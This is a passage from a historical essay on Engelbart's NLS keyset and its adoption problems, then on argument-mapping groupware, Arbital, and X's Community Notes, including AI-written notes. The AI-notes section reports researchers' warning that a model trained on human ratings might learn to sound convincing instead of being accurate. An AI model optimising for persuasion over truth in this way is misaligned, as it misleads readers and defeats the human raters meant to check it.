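The code was binary, with the keys worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from right to left. To type a letter, the user pressed the keys that added up to its place in the alphabet. For C, the third letter, the user pressed 1 and 2 together. Holding down mouse buttons changed what a chord meant, much as a shift key does. David Maynard, who programmed NLS in the 1970s, gives the whole code in *IDE Nostalgia*, and these lines from it show the pattern (a filled circle is a pressed key).

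| Keys | No mouse button | Middle button | Left button | Left and middle buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ○○○○● | a | A | ! | Show one level less |
| ○○○●○ | b | B | " | Show one level deeper |
| ○●●○● | m | M | * | Show statement numbers |
| ●○●●● | w | W | 7 | Show all lines, all levels |
| ●●○○○ | x | X | 8 | Show one line, one level |

The last column contains view specifications, or "viewspecs". NLS stored every text as an outline of separate "statements", and a viewspec changed how much of the outline the screen showed without changing the text. In a report with five chapters, each divided into sections, viewspec x would show only five lines, one for each chapter. Viewspec b would then add the section headings, and w would restore the full text.

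In *IDE Nostalgia*, Maynard explains how he would add a new command to the system's own code. He used x to turn a file into a list of its procedures and found one that resembled what he wanted. He entered c and b for "Copy Branch", clicked the procedure, clicked the place where the copy should go, and clicked again to confirm. Then he entered r and w for "Replace Word", clicked the old name and typed a new one. He remembers this taking less than two seconds, which seems too short given that he had to type a name, but he used no menus and kept his eyes on the code. It worked best late at night, when few other people were sharing the computer.

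To reach this speed, a learner had to memorize the chords, the effect of the mouse buttons, the two-letter commands and the viewspecs, and get used to writing everything as an outline. The laboratory printed a wallet-sized card of the codes, which people kept beside their terminals.

### How hard was the keyset?

Engelbart claimed that a user with "but a few hours practice" got some practical value from the keyset. He and a colleague had used it in an experiment on whether a computer could teach a physical skill. The experiment revealed little about teaching, because people learned the keyset easily whatever method they used. Maynard became proficient in about two days, and he could type with one hand on the keyset long before he could touch-type with two. He thought the code was easy for anyone familiar with binary arithmetic, which programmers are more likely to know than lawyers or diplomats.

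These two accounts are compatible, since a person can get some use out of a skill before becoming fluent in it. Both cover only the chords. Siencnik's reading notes on *Bootstrapping* (2000), Thierry Bardini's history of the laboratory, record about ten hours of exercises just to get the system working. In his 1973 paper, Engelbart still envisioned years of training for serious users.

Paul McJones worked for Xerox in Palo Alto from late 1976 to early 1981 and helped write the software for an office computer called the Star. He and his colleagues used the Alto, an experimental personal computer from Xerox's research centre, PARC. McJones (2014) is fairly sure that most Altos came with a keyset, but he knew of only one or two people who used it. He recalls that the mouse was quick to learn, while the keyset took more time than most people were willing to give it.

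McJones's colleagues were professional programmers who could surely have learned 31 chords, but they had little reason to. Most Alto software used only the mouse, as Maynard points out, and the program that made the most use of the keyset at PARC was a maze game. An engineer who spent two days on the keyset would have gained almost nothing, so McJones's recollection is poor evidence that the skill was difficult. But he also remembers a colleague, Donald Wallace, who had come from Engelbart's laboratory and used an editor that imitated NLS. The others enjoyed Wallace's demonstrations and then went back to their usual editors. They could see what a skilled user gained on the same computers they used, and they still didn't think it was worth the effort.

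### The first outside users

The first outsiders Engelbart tried to recruit were computer researchers. ARPA was building a network, the ARPANET, to connect the computer centres it funded, and in 1967 he volunteered to run its information service, the Network Information Center. According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), his staff were not pleased. He saw the network's researchers as the next group of NLS users, similar to his own programmers but more varied. When he asked them what services they wanted, they gave vague and often contradictory answers, and some saw little need for the Center.

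The center went online in late 1971. Its users mostly thought of it as a library, but Engelbart wanted them to do their work in NLS. NLS had its own mail, and a permanent archive of messages and documents called the Journal, but the researchers could already send messages with simpler programs. Richard Watson, who had recently joined the laboratory, wrote in January 1972 that people at a network meeting regarded it as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he wrote that the staff had sometimes failed to notice what users needed because they had often had to see the network's needs "in NLS terms". Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the center, complained that the laboratory treated it as a "foster child".

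Some researchers outside Engelbart's laboratory did want to use NLS. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, recalls using it heavily to write and share documents. In remarks collected by the Doug Engelbart Institute, he says that in 1974 he and his colleagues used it over the network to write the first complete draft of TCP, a basic protocol of the internet. The institute also points to later users in Germany and Australia. But Cerf and his colleagues were computer scientists who wrote long technical documents together, so their work was similar to the daily work of Engelbart's own staff.

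The Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, was a harder test. *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (Bair, 1974) describes it as the first place where people used the system for something other than developing it. The 20 people in the study had not volunteered but were included because of where they worked. Their managers neither rewarded them for taking part nor reduced their other work. Bair, who is listed among Engelbart's staff from those years, followed them for seven months, interviewed them, and compared their attitudes with those of a similar group who did not use NLS. He also had them correct a paragraph full of errors. These methods could show whether people liked the system and could operate it, but not whether they solved harder problems with it, which was Engelbart's main claim. Bair observed that the previous ten years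 of effort had gone into developing the system, not studying its effects.

In 1974 Engelbart's laboratory began selling subscriptions to its system. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, ran a dedicated machine for the service in Cupertino, California, and most of the clients were government offices. In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, Engelbart (1978) concedes that a commercial service may look strange for a research institute, but says he saw no other option. He believed that the hardest problems concerned people and organisations, and that he could study them only among people who used the tools every day for their own work.

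Most of these clients did not get the system that Engelbart had demonstrated in 1968. Augmentation Research Center's *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976), the laboratory's own report on the years 1972 to 1974, says that most outside users had only a typewriter version, because suitable cheap displays were hard to find. Their terminals printed on paper, so they couldn't point at a word with a mouse or watch an outline fold and unfold. They still had to learn the commands and the outline structure, but without the display that made them worth learning. The laboratory developed a box that added these abilities to an ordinary display, but it cost about $2,000 and was only just coming into use in mid-1974.

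The laboratory's trainers, Dirk van Nouhuys and James Bair, called their user guides exhaustive and hard to read. They reported that few people used the workbooks, which gave instructions keystroke by keystroke, and that hardly anyone seemed to read the documents on the philosophy behind the system. Courses worked for people who kept using NLS afterwards. Live help also worked well, often when a beginner saw that an experienced acquaintance was logged in and asked a question. But even the laboratory's local users "paid lip service to developing their skill", preferred to get on with their work, and stayed away from the advanced seminars.

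### Where bootstrapping failed

Engelbart's strategy was to have the builders use their own tools. Programmers who depend on a system every day will find its faults quickly and have a strong reason to fix them, but they can't easily find the faults that only other people would notice. In the 1976 report, Watson, Engelbart and their colleague James Norton admitted that the laboratory had designed NLS assuming that people would work in it every day and so would soon become experts. Their experience with clients showed that becoming an expert would take a good while, and that even future experts had to get through a difficult period first.

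The staff's experience with NLS was a poor guide to what a busy office would put up with. They had chosen to work on the system, and learning it was part of their job, whereas the Air Force employees at Rome had to fit it in around their existing duties. The staff could also ask an expert in the same room, and a programmer who disliked a command might even be able to change it.

To some extent, Engelbart had chosen this kind of user on purpose. Bardini writes, in a passage quoted in *Turing Complete User*, that Engelbart was interested in "building the person who could use the computer". He wanted trained teams who would keep improving their methods, and he never claimed that NLS would suit a casual visitor. Designing for such teams was reasonable, but he was wrong to expect ordinary organisations to produce them without much more help than the laboratory had planned to give.

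The system's benefits for groups made it harder to spread. Engelbart argued in 1978 that each tool became more valuable when people used it with the others, and the whole system became more valuable when a community used it together. A shared archive, for example, is much more useful when everyone's documents are in it. Yet Watson, Engelbart and Norton were by then advising clients to try NLS with a small group before adopting it broadly, because the cost and disruption were so large. This was sensible advice, but it meant that clients would judge the system when it was least useful to them.

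The laboratory tried to make its system easier to adopt. It added help commands and features for beginners, and asked each client to appoint a "workshop architect", someone who knew the organisation and could introduce the technology in stages. It also hired an operations researcher who had little interest in the technology for its own sake, to find out what users needed and whether they were getting it. Then funding changed and the laboratory needed trained people elsewhere, so it suspended this work.

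### Staff, management and money

William English, who had done the main engineering on the mouse, left for PARC in 1970 or 1971, as did Jeff Rulifson and other veterans. Bardini's book, according to Siencnik's notes on it, links the departures to a disagreement about hardware. Engelbart wanted to keep using large shared computers, while PARC went on to build the Alto for individual users.

In January 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups, or "PODs", which had to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss the laboratory and their own development. According to Bardini and Friedewald, staff complained in these meetings that they had no clear roles or goals, and that Engelbart would go off alone and come back with surprises. Some of them then attended Erhard Seminars Training, a confrontational self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini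 and Friedewald believe the episode marked the beginning of the laboratory's collapse. Their account of the seminars relies heavily on a fictionalised version by Jacques Vallée, a former staff member, which they interpret using a theory of how crowds choose scapegoats. Memos from the time are better evidence, and they show a divided staff who still mostly believed in Engelbart's goal.

ARPA had funded the laboratory since 1963 but stopped in 1974, by Bardini and Friedewald's account. Its last large contract was worth $2.27 million. In 1977 SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) decided to move NLS to a commercial owner. It advertised for bids and chose Tymshare, which began to market the system as Augment in 1978. McDonnell Douglas acquired Tymshare in 1984. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment* records that McDonnell Douglas later gave Augment to Engelbart's organisation,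 whose staff kept using it until 2011.

Bad management and the loss of funding hurt, but they can't be the main explanation. The network's researchers were already unenthusiastic in 1971 and 1972, while ARPA was still paying. Their complaints may have contributed to ARPA's decision to stop, in which case the system lost its funding partly because it had failed to win users. Two companies then had Augment to sell for most of a decade, with a sales force that the laboratory had never had. The internal troubles probably did the most damage by making it harder for the laboratory to learn from its clients, just when it had begun to have some.

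### The effect of personal computers

Engelbart and Lehtman (1988), in *Working Together*, partly blame the personal computer for the system's failure to spread. People were frustrated with slow, overloaded shared machines, so they welcomed a computer of their own. But early personal computers were usually not connected to each other, and their software helped individuals write and calculate while neglecting tools for groups. Engelbart's system ran on a mainframe and was most useful to a whole organisation, so it had little chance in that market.

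This explains the 1980s well, but not the early 1970s, when researchers had no personal computers to buy and many of them still avoided NLS. It also doesn't explain why McJones's colleagues, who had an NLS-like editor on a networked personal computer, went back to their old editors. The two periods probably need different explanations. At first, outsiders had to learn a lot before they got much benefit from NLS, and the laboratory's staff were slow to see this because they had already learned it. Later, cheap computers gave people some of the benefits on the first day, which removed most of the remaining reason to persist with NLS.

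The staff who left for PARC may have done more to spread Engelbart's inventions than his subscription service did. Watson, Engelbart and Norton mention studies of technology developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that about 90 per cent of successful transfers to industry happened because students or staff took a job at a firm, learned about its problems and brought in something they already knew. The mouse reached Xerox in roughly this way, and English was working on improved models there by 1973. But people who change jobs bring what is useful for their new employer's problems. PARC's researchers wanted a computer that a beginner could use, so they kept the mouse and dropped most of the training.

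### Tricycles and bicycles

Engelbart never accepted that he should have made NLS easy to learn. In his 1973 paper he wrote that designers often overemphasize ease of learning. For operations that people perform constantly, he argued, faster work justifies the extra training, and nobody expects to learn to drive a car without effort. His best-known version of the argument compares tricycles with bicycles. *Tricycles vs. Training Wheels* (Lloyd, 2006) quotes him saying, at a symposium on the fiftieth anniversary of Bush's memex essay, that a bicycle is "very unnatural and very hard to learn compared to a tricycle", yet practically everyone over the age of five prefers one. He thought the market had favored products that were easy to learn, and that people were therefore automating their old work instead of moving on to something new.

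Alan Kay, who had helped design the interface at PARC, largely agreed with him. He compared the computers of the time to a wonderful bicycle with training wheels that nobody tried to take off because nobody knew they were there. Kay apologized for his part in this, saying that PARC had made its interface easy because it was meant for children, even though children are the people who will spend hours learning to hit a baseball or master a video game.

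The argument from efficiency holds only for people who use the system heavily. Suppose the keyset takes 16 hours to learn and saves one second per command. Someone who gives 1,000 commands a day saves about 17 minutes a day and recovers the 16 hours in roughly 58 working days. Someone who gives 50 commands a day needs more than four years. Engelbart's programmers were heavy users, but most office workers in 1975 would have been near the low end of this range. Engelbart correctly expected that people would eventually spend all day at a terminal, but a client in 1975 had to pay immediately for training in a way of working that might be normal in twenty years.

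The comparison with bicycles also leaves out some of the reasons people are willing to learn. A child on a tricycle sees older children riding bicycles, and once she learns, she can ride alone and on any bicycle she finds. Skill with the keyset was useful only in one laboratory and a few client offices. Touch typing may be a better comparison. Maynard considers it much harder to learn than the keyset, yet many people learned it because typewriters were everywhere and employers would pay for the skill. This supports Engelbart's view that ordinary people will master difficult tools. It also suggests that the lack of places to use the keyset held it back more than its difficulty did.

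The parts of NLS that spread mostly help a single person almost immediately. Engelbart and Lehtman list full-screen editing, the mouse, links between documents and consistent commands. Links need documents that other people have written, but a reader only has to click. They name outline editors, recorded group discussion and tools for teams among the ideas that had only recently gained recognition by 1988. Most of these need practice, or colleagues who have also changed how they work.

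The mouse weakens the tricycle argument because it was both easy to learn and fast to use. Engelbart's team tested its speed and accuracy against a light pen, a joystick and a knee-operated device, and the mouse beat them all. A beginner could use it within minutes, and experts had no reason to give it up. So a designer does not always have to choose between beginners and skilled users. By 1988 Engelbart had moved closer to this view. He and Lehtman wrote that even an expert is a novice in the parts of a system that he seldom uses, so a good system needs easy features for simple tasks as well as advanced ones that reward people as they improve.

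## What happened when software asked groups to structure and check claims together?

Engelbart's imaginary architect recorded the reasoning behind his design so that other people could inspect it. From about 1970, other researchers tried to build systems in which groups would record their questions, possible answers and arguments so that anyone could search and challenge them. These systems are the closest forerunners of the claim maps and shared fact-checking tools that people in AI safety now propose. Most of the earlier systems attracted few lasting users. Community Notes on X reaches a very large audience, but its readers need to do almost nothing.

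### Issues, positions and arguments

The design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz described "issue-based information systems", or IBIS, in 1970. Rittel was interested in planning problems, where people often disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. In an IBIS, people sort a discussion into issues (questions), positions (possible answers) and arguments for or against each position.

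Suppose the residents of an apartment block have to replace a failing boiler. Their record might begin like this:

- Issue: How should we heat the building?
  - Position: Install a new gas boiler.
    - For: It costs the least to install.
    - Against: Gas may become more expensive.
  - Position: Install a heat pump.
    - For: It would cost less to run.
    - Against: Our radiators are too small for it.

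A resident who likes the heat pump could answer the last argument by opening a new issue about who would pay for larger radiators. Someone who moved in a month later could see what the others had considered without reading all their emails. The record also makes some gaps easy to notice, such as a position that nobody has argued against. But the notation doesn't include a method for weighing new radiators against years of lower bills, so the residents still have to decide that themselves.

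In 1988 Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman of MCC, an Austin research consortium of American computer companies, described gIBIS, software that displayed a discussion as a coloured map. Each issue, position or argument was a box with a short title and some text behind it, and labelled links showed which boxes supported, opposed or answered others. Several people could add to the same map from their own workstations. Before adding a remark, they normally had to decide what kind it was and what it replied to.

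Burgess Yakemovic and Conklin's *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (1990) describes how a team at the computer maker NCR used the method on a commercial product. The team started with indented text, much like the list above, and later moved the record into gIBIS. While reorganising the material, they found design questions they had overlooked, so the method had some practical value for a team with real deadlines. But Conklin was studying his own invention and had no second team for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the notation. Carefully rereading ordinary meeting notes might have exposed some of the same gaps.

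Conklin later helped turn gIBIS into a commercial product, and its ideas passed into a program called Compendium. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), who had built and used these systems, reviewed their experience in *Hypermedia support for argumentation-based rationale* and identified a "capture problem". A record is useful only if people put good material into it, but entering the material disrupts their work, and few teams can spare someone just to document decisions. Contributors have to separate, classify, name and connect their ideas while trying to have a conversation. They also need to benefit from the record quickly, because helping whoever maintains the product in five years gives them little reason to make the effort today.

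Compendium's developers responded by making the map part of the meeting. A trained facilitator builds it on a shared screen while people talk. Participants can see that the facilitator has recorded their views, and can correct any misunderstandings. Buckingham Shum and colleagues report that this can make conflicts less personal and keep a meeting moving. They call the process "constructively disruptive" because it slows people down enough to stop them losing information. Organisations can save a set of standard questions as a template and reuse it at the next meeting.

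More than 100 projects used Compendium between 1995 and 2005, including one that assessed risks across a whole enterprise. This is good evidence that groups can map arguments when they have skilled help. It is much weaker evidence of general demand, because it amounts to only about ten projects a year and the review relies on case studies, download figures and an active community of users. The review attributes the "familiar complaints of intrusiveness" partly to users' reluctance to practise. Engelbart had said much the same about NLS, though someone who only wants to settle one practical question may reasonably disagree with both.

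### Who does the work and who gets the benefit

Jonathan Grudin, who was also at MCC, had a different explanation for why tools for groups kept failing. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), he argued that software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) often requires extra work from people who do not directly benefit from it. His main example was automatic meeting scheduling. A manager would enter the names of the people she wanted to see, and the program would search their electronic calendars for a time when everyone was free.

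The feature might save a manager with eight staff two hours of phone calls a week, while each of the staff spends two minutes a day keeping an electronic calendar they would not otherwise need. Over a five-day week, the staff do 80 minutes of extra work and the manager saves 120 minutes, so the group gains 40 minutes. But each member of staff loses ten minutes a week and all the savings go to the manager, so they have little reason to keep using the calendar unless she makes them.

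The feature gets worse quickly when a few people stop keeping their calendars. If an employee leaves her calendar blank, the program treats all her time as free. If she is actually busy half the time, about half of the meetings that include her will clash with something. If two such people must attend, about three quarters will. The manager soon learns to phone everyone anyway. Grudin drew on field research by Susan Ehrlich, who found that the people who kept electronic calendars were mostly managers with secretaries to maintain them. Even meetings between managers were awkward to schedule automatically, because an empty hour in a manager's calendar was often unavailable, so others had to ask the secretary.

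Grudin saw the same pattern in spoken comments attached to documents. Speaking is quicker than typing, so the commenter saves time, but the recipient has to listen to the whole recording and type out any suggested changes.

Grudin thought companies kept paying for such products because managers imagined using them themselves, and their intuition about word processors and spreadsheets had usually been reliable. A manager who likes a word processor can reasonably guess that other people will like it too, but the same guess fails for a scheduler because her subordinates will use it in a completely different way. Designers of project management software made a related mistake. They worked on attractive displays for the manager, who already had a reason to use the program, instead of making it easier for everyone else to enter information.

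Grudin expanded the analysis into eight challenges in his 1994 article, *Groupware and Social Dynamics*. ("Groupware" is software for groups.) The table gives an example of each challenge from the article.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Some people do the work and others benefit | Staff keep calendars so that a manager can schedule meetings |
| The tool needs many users, and each is tempted to leave the work to others | A company's voice messaging caught on only after management removed the receptionists who took messages |
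| The tool upsets social or political arrangements | Employees who reported a problem got automatic requests for progress reports to the chief executive, so they stopped reporting problems |
| Real work departs from official procedure | A chocolate factory let a customer change Friday's order until one o'clock on Monday, which caused trouble for its new ordering system |
| People seldom need the group features | Authors write alone most of the time and won't give up a favourite word processor for the sake of co-writing |
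| Tests are slow and unreliable | A research laboratory tested a co-writing program on more than ten of its members, but months later nobody there was using it |
| Developers' intuitions mislead them | Managers sponsor products that would help managers |
| The way a tool is introduced can ruin it | A program for teams of five nurses fails if only one nurse in five likes it at first |

Grudin describes a management group that considered using an issue-based system to record issues, arguments, counter-arguments and decisions. The group dropped the plan because its manager wanted it to project a strong sense of consensus, and a permanent record of who had opposed what was politically unacceptable. Making the program easier to use would not have changed the manager's mind, because he or she objected to its main function, which was to preserve disagreement so that people could examine it later.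 Some people in charge will likely object to tools that expose weak arguments for the same reason.

Email avoided most of these difficulties. The sender, who usually wants something, does the typing, and the recipient can read the message quickly at a convenient time. Email is useful even if only one other person has it. People could write formally or casually, as they already did in letters and conversation. Grudin also noticed that email spread largely from universities and public institutions, and that it sometimes made managers' lives harder because their staff could now write directly to people above them. So a tool could succeed without mainly serving the people who approved its purchase.

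Grudin based his analysis on developers' experience, accounts of failed products and other researchers' studies, and he warned that nobody could reliably predict success or failure from it. Shared calendars, his best example of failure, are now common in offices, and in 2002 he published a paper with Leysia Palen on how groups had successfully adopted such software. Their adoption is at least consistent with his original argument. Once people had a computer on their desk or in their pocket, many wanted an electronic calendar for their own appointments and reminders, so the manager's scheduler could use information they were already entering for themselves. Duckert and Bjørn, in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later* (2024), found that the social and organisational challenges had mostly stayed the same. They revised the ones about cooperation,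 because groupware is now everywhere and one of its problems is that colleagues can reach each other too easily.

### Why people resist declaring structure

The Coordinator, a 1980s mail program based on a theory of conversation, required users to label each message as a request, a promise or another type, which ordinary email did not. Grudin cites a study of one workplace where users complained that the program did not fit the way they worked. Management urged them to keep using it, but one user threw the software and its manuals out of his office, and the group gave it up after six weeks.

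Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall tried to explain such reactions in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999). Both had built systems in which users organised information, and they compared these with argument-mapping tools, expert systems and other groupware. They used "formality" to mean any structure that users must declare so that a computer can process it, such as a category, a link type or a form field. They gave several reasons why users avoid it.

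The simplest difficulty is the effort required. In conversation, a resident can just say "my sister has a heat pump and she hates it." To put this in the map, she must also choose a category, write a title and find the right place for it. Another difficulty is that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can act on it but have never put it into words. The resident may distrust the heating contractor because of how he answered a question, and she might struggle to express this as an argument against a position.

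Shipman and Marshall were particularly concerned about structure that people have to declare too early. The resident does not yet know whether her sister's experience is an argument against all heat pumps, a complaint about one noisy model, or a reason to open a new issue about maintenance. She may find out by talking about it. If the software makes her choose first, she will either guess or keep quiet, and a wrong guess leaves the group with a misleading map that someone has to repair. The right structure also depends on the purpose. Residents choosing a system might organise the material by type of heating, but they may want it organised by cost when they apply for a loan.

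They recommended letting people start with plain text or a rough arrangement on the screen and add structure later, when they could see a use for it. A program could also suggest structure based on what users had already done. For example, if someone keeps placing three notes close together, the program might propose grouping them.

Buckingham Shum and colleagues reply that insight into a complicated decision does not come "for free", because someone has to put in the effort at some point. When the resident has to decide what her sister's experience proves, she may realise that it proves very little. On this view, the annoying step is also the useful one. I think both sides are partly right, and that timing matters a good deal. Sorting out an argument after an hour of discussion can clarify it, but having to sort each sentence before saying it mostly interrupts the discussion.

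### Arbital

The AI safety community also tried to build this kind of tool. In the summer of 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed a website to a programmer he knew. The programmer said no at first but later changed his mind, and two more people eventually joined him. The site, called Arbital, was meant to improve both explanation and debate on the internet.

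To explain topics, Arbital had articles that listed their prerequisites, and alternative versions for readers with different backgrounds. Its guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, used readers' answers about what they already knew to choose a suitable route through the material. For debate, Arbital had pages that each stated a single claim. Users could estimate the claim's probability, see others' estimates, and discuss it underneath. Other pages could link to the same claim, so that people would not have to restart the same argument each time it came up.

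Yudkowsky wrote extensively about AI alignment for the site, and a few volunteers wrote good articles on mathematics, but hardly anyone else wrote much. The team focused first on mathematics, then on debate, and then on a form of blogging. Each version needed many contributors, and too few people took part. The developers stopped in 2017, and LessWrong later took over the articles.

The Arbital team could have tested demand less expensively, for example by asking twenty people to write explanations in an ordinary shared document before building special software. They collected some early evidence that interest was low but kept building. Arbital's failure shows that a friendly community with a strong interest in careful argument did not supply enough writers by itself. The complete system might still have succeeded, since important parts of Yudkowsky's design never reached users.

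Grudin's imbalance between work and benefit applies to Arbital, since the writer spends days on an explanation that helps strangers. But Wikipedia thrives despite the same imbalance, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Wikipedia has so many readers that it needs only a tiny fraction of them to write. If one reader in a thousand contributes, a site with ten million readers has 10,000 writers, and a site with 5,000 readers has five. A blogger who moved a discussion to Arbital would also have left behind her existing readers.

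### How Community Notes works

X, then called Twitter, began testing what is now Community Notes in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and tick reasons such as "cites high-quality sources". New contributors start by rating notes and may write them once their ratings have proved reliable. If a note qualifies, X shows it to everyone beneath the post.

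A simple majority would not work well here, because a large group of partisans could approve any note that embarrassed the other side. X instead uses what researchers call a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with different views both find helpful. It does not ask anyone about their politics. It looks for patterns in past ratings and fits a model with this form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

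The algorithm finds the values that best match all the ratings, with a penalty that keeps them small unless the ratings clearly support larger ones. The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared opinions. If a rater and a note both have positive viewpoint scores, or both have negative ones, the model predicts a higher rating. The helpfulness score reflects the approval that remains after this adjustment, and X normally shows a note when the score reaches about 0.40.

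In a hypothetical example, two notes each get 1,000 ratings, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with viewpoint scores of 1 and −1. The first note gets 900 ratings from one camp, of which 90 per cent are "helpful", and 100 from the other, of which 10 per cent are. The second note gets 500 ratings from each camp, and 82 per cent of each camp's ratings are "helpful". Each note therefore has 820 "helpful" ratings.

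If we ignore the penalty, the model fits the first note's ratings with a viewpoint score of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of only 0.1. (The predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the friendly camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the other.) The second note has a viewpoint score of zero and a helpfulness score of 0.42, so X would show it and not the first. In practice, the algorithm has further checks, and few people fit neatly into two camps.

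Community Notes avoids several of the problems that hurt the older systems. Readers don't have to install anything, learn a notation or join a debate, because notes appear where they are already looking. Contributors write ordinary sentences and declare structure only by ticking a few boxes. The algorithm infers the division between viewpoints from their behaviour, which is close to what Shipman and Marshall recommended. Volunteers still do the work while others benefit, but X has so many users that only a small share need to volunteer.

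It also has a much narrower purpose than gIBIS or Arbital had. A note corrects or qualifies one post, or sometimes an image that appears in many posts. Notes do not build up a lasting account of the arguments on both sides of a question, so a reader will not find out from them whether heat pumps are a good idea.

### What the notes achieve

In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked a sample of displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 per cent of them accurate. The result may not carry over to breaking news from a war, because good sources on vaccines are easier to find.

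Notes also reduce sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They estimated how each post with a visible note would have spread without it by combining the records of similar posts whose notes X had not displayed. Reposts fell by about 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life. If these averages described one typical post, only about a quarter of its reposts would have come after the note, because 12 is about a quarter of 46. Displaying notes sooner could therefore help considerably more than improving how they are written.

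The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million notes that volunteers had written on X by March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent of them never appeared publicly. The share of English notes that X displayed fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Notes that did appear took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few notes that wait for months can greatly raise such an average, so a typical displayed note probably appeared sooner.

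Many hidden notes are wrong, biased or attached to posts that need no correction. But some are accurate and stay hidden because raters from one side will not approve them or because too few people rate them. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes the displayed notes more trustworthy, and it also makes the system weakest on the subjects that divide people most. Lowering the threshold would release more of the accurate notes, along with more partisan ones.

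### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that write notes. These systems begin with posts for which users have requested a note, and X labels the notes they write. Only people can rate notes, and an AI-written note has to meet the same standard of agreement as any other.

Some evidence already suggested that AI could help write notes. In a 2024 experiment, Soham De and colleagues used a language model to combine several existing notes on a post into one, then chose the version that a range of raters seemed most likely to accept. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three times out of four. Volunteers had already found most of the relevant facts, and the model was used to find wording that more people would accept. That is easier than researching a new claim an hour after somebody posts it.

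In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Haiwen Li and colleagues, who include members of the X team, argue for letting AI write notes that people then rate. AI could cover far more posts and respond much faster, and people's ratings could help train it to write better notes. They also warn that a model trained on ratings might learn to sound convincing instead of being accurate, that volunteers might lose interest in writing when a machine does it faster, and that raters might be unable to keep up.

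The last danger is that AI-written notes could spread ratings too thinly. If 1,000 notes a day share 50,000 ratings, each gets 50 on average. If AI systems raise the number to 5,000 notes and people do no more rating, each gets ten. All notes, including the good ones, could then wait longer for enough ratings. X can reduce the problem by limiting how many notes the weaker AI writers may submit, but raters' attention will still be in short supply because notes are so easy to produce.

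### Can language models do the structuring?

A language model could remove much of the work that discouraged people from using gIBIS. The residents could meet as usual, record the discussion, and have a model do the four tasks that Buckingham Shum and colleagues list: separate the ideas, classify them, name them, and connect them into a map. The resident could mention her sister's heat pump without deciding what it proves, and the model could reorganise the material by cost in a minute if the group later needed that. The model would also reduce the imbalance that Grudin described, because nobody would have to enter data for someone else's benefit.

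The residents would still have to agree that the map was right. The model might record the issue as "How should we heat the building?" when some residents think the real question is whether to insulate it first. Whoever frames the issue influences which answers look relevant, and a neat diagram can make one person's framing look like the group's. With a human facilitator, people watch the map develop and can object to it. If they receive a finished map by email, most will probably only glance at it, and the one who cares most will make the corrections. A model could build the map live on a screen, as a facilitator does, but then the residents would have to give it some of their attention during the meeting, which is part of what people disliked about the older tools.

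Keeping the map current is a separate problem. Grudin pointed out in 1988 that project management software depended on people entering what had happened in meetings and telephone calls. A model can now process a recorded meeting or a thread of emails, but it will miss what two residents agree on the stairs unless one of them reports it. More recording would fill some of these gaps and would also make people more careful about what they say. Some might try to evade it, like the employees Grudin described who wrote a program to change the dates on their files when the monitoring became intrusive.

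Some people will not want the map, however little work it takes. The manager who wanted to project consensus objected to having a record at all, and would have objected more strongly to a model that produced one automatically after every meeting. Others will have no use for it. A language model would have made Arbital's shared claims easier to write, and its developers could have filled the site with explanations in a week, but a blogger's readers would still have been somewhere else. The groups most likely to maintain such a map are those that already have to justify their decisions to someone who will check, such as an engineering team that faces a safety review.

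## What did Nielsen and Matuschak add, and what did their own tools show about use?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had done research on quantum computing, and Andy Matuschak, an interface designer who had helped build iOS at Apple, took up Engelbart's question in the late 2010s. They thought computers had done far less for human thought than Engelbart and Kay had hoped, and they wanted to know why. They built an online introduction to quantum computing that helps readers remember what it teaches, and published figures on how people used it.

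### Outsourcing and transformation

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Shan Carter and Nielsen (2017) distinguish two things a person might want from a computer. Cognitive outsourcing provides an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go or the temperature in Tokyo in five days. Cognitive transformation provides a new way of thinking. For example, a practised Photoshop user can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", which nobody could have thought before the program had layers and a clone stamp. Carter and Nielsen regard words, maps and algebra as older examples of cognitive transformation. Other people invented them, and we absorbed them so early that we hardly notice using them.

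This is a higher standard than augmentation. The manager's spreadsheet augments her thinking even if she approaches her next problem exactly as before, but it has transformed her thinking only if she gains something lasting, such as a habit of asking which assumption a plan depends on most.

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. To make a typeface bold, a simple program would thicken every line, and the small enclosed space at the top of a capital A would start to fill. An expert keeps the letter legible by lowering the crossbar and thickening the inside of the strokes less than the outside. Experts have many such rules, and writing them all into a conventional program would take an immense amount of work.

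The font tool picks up the rules from examples instead:

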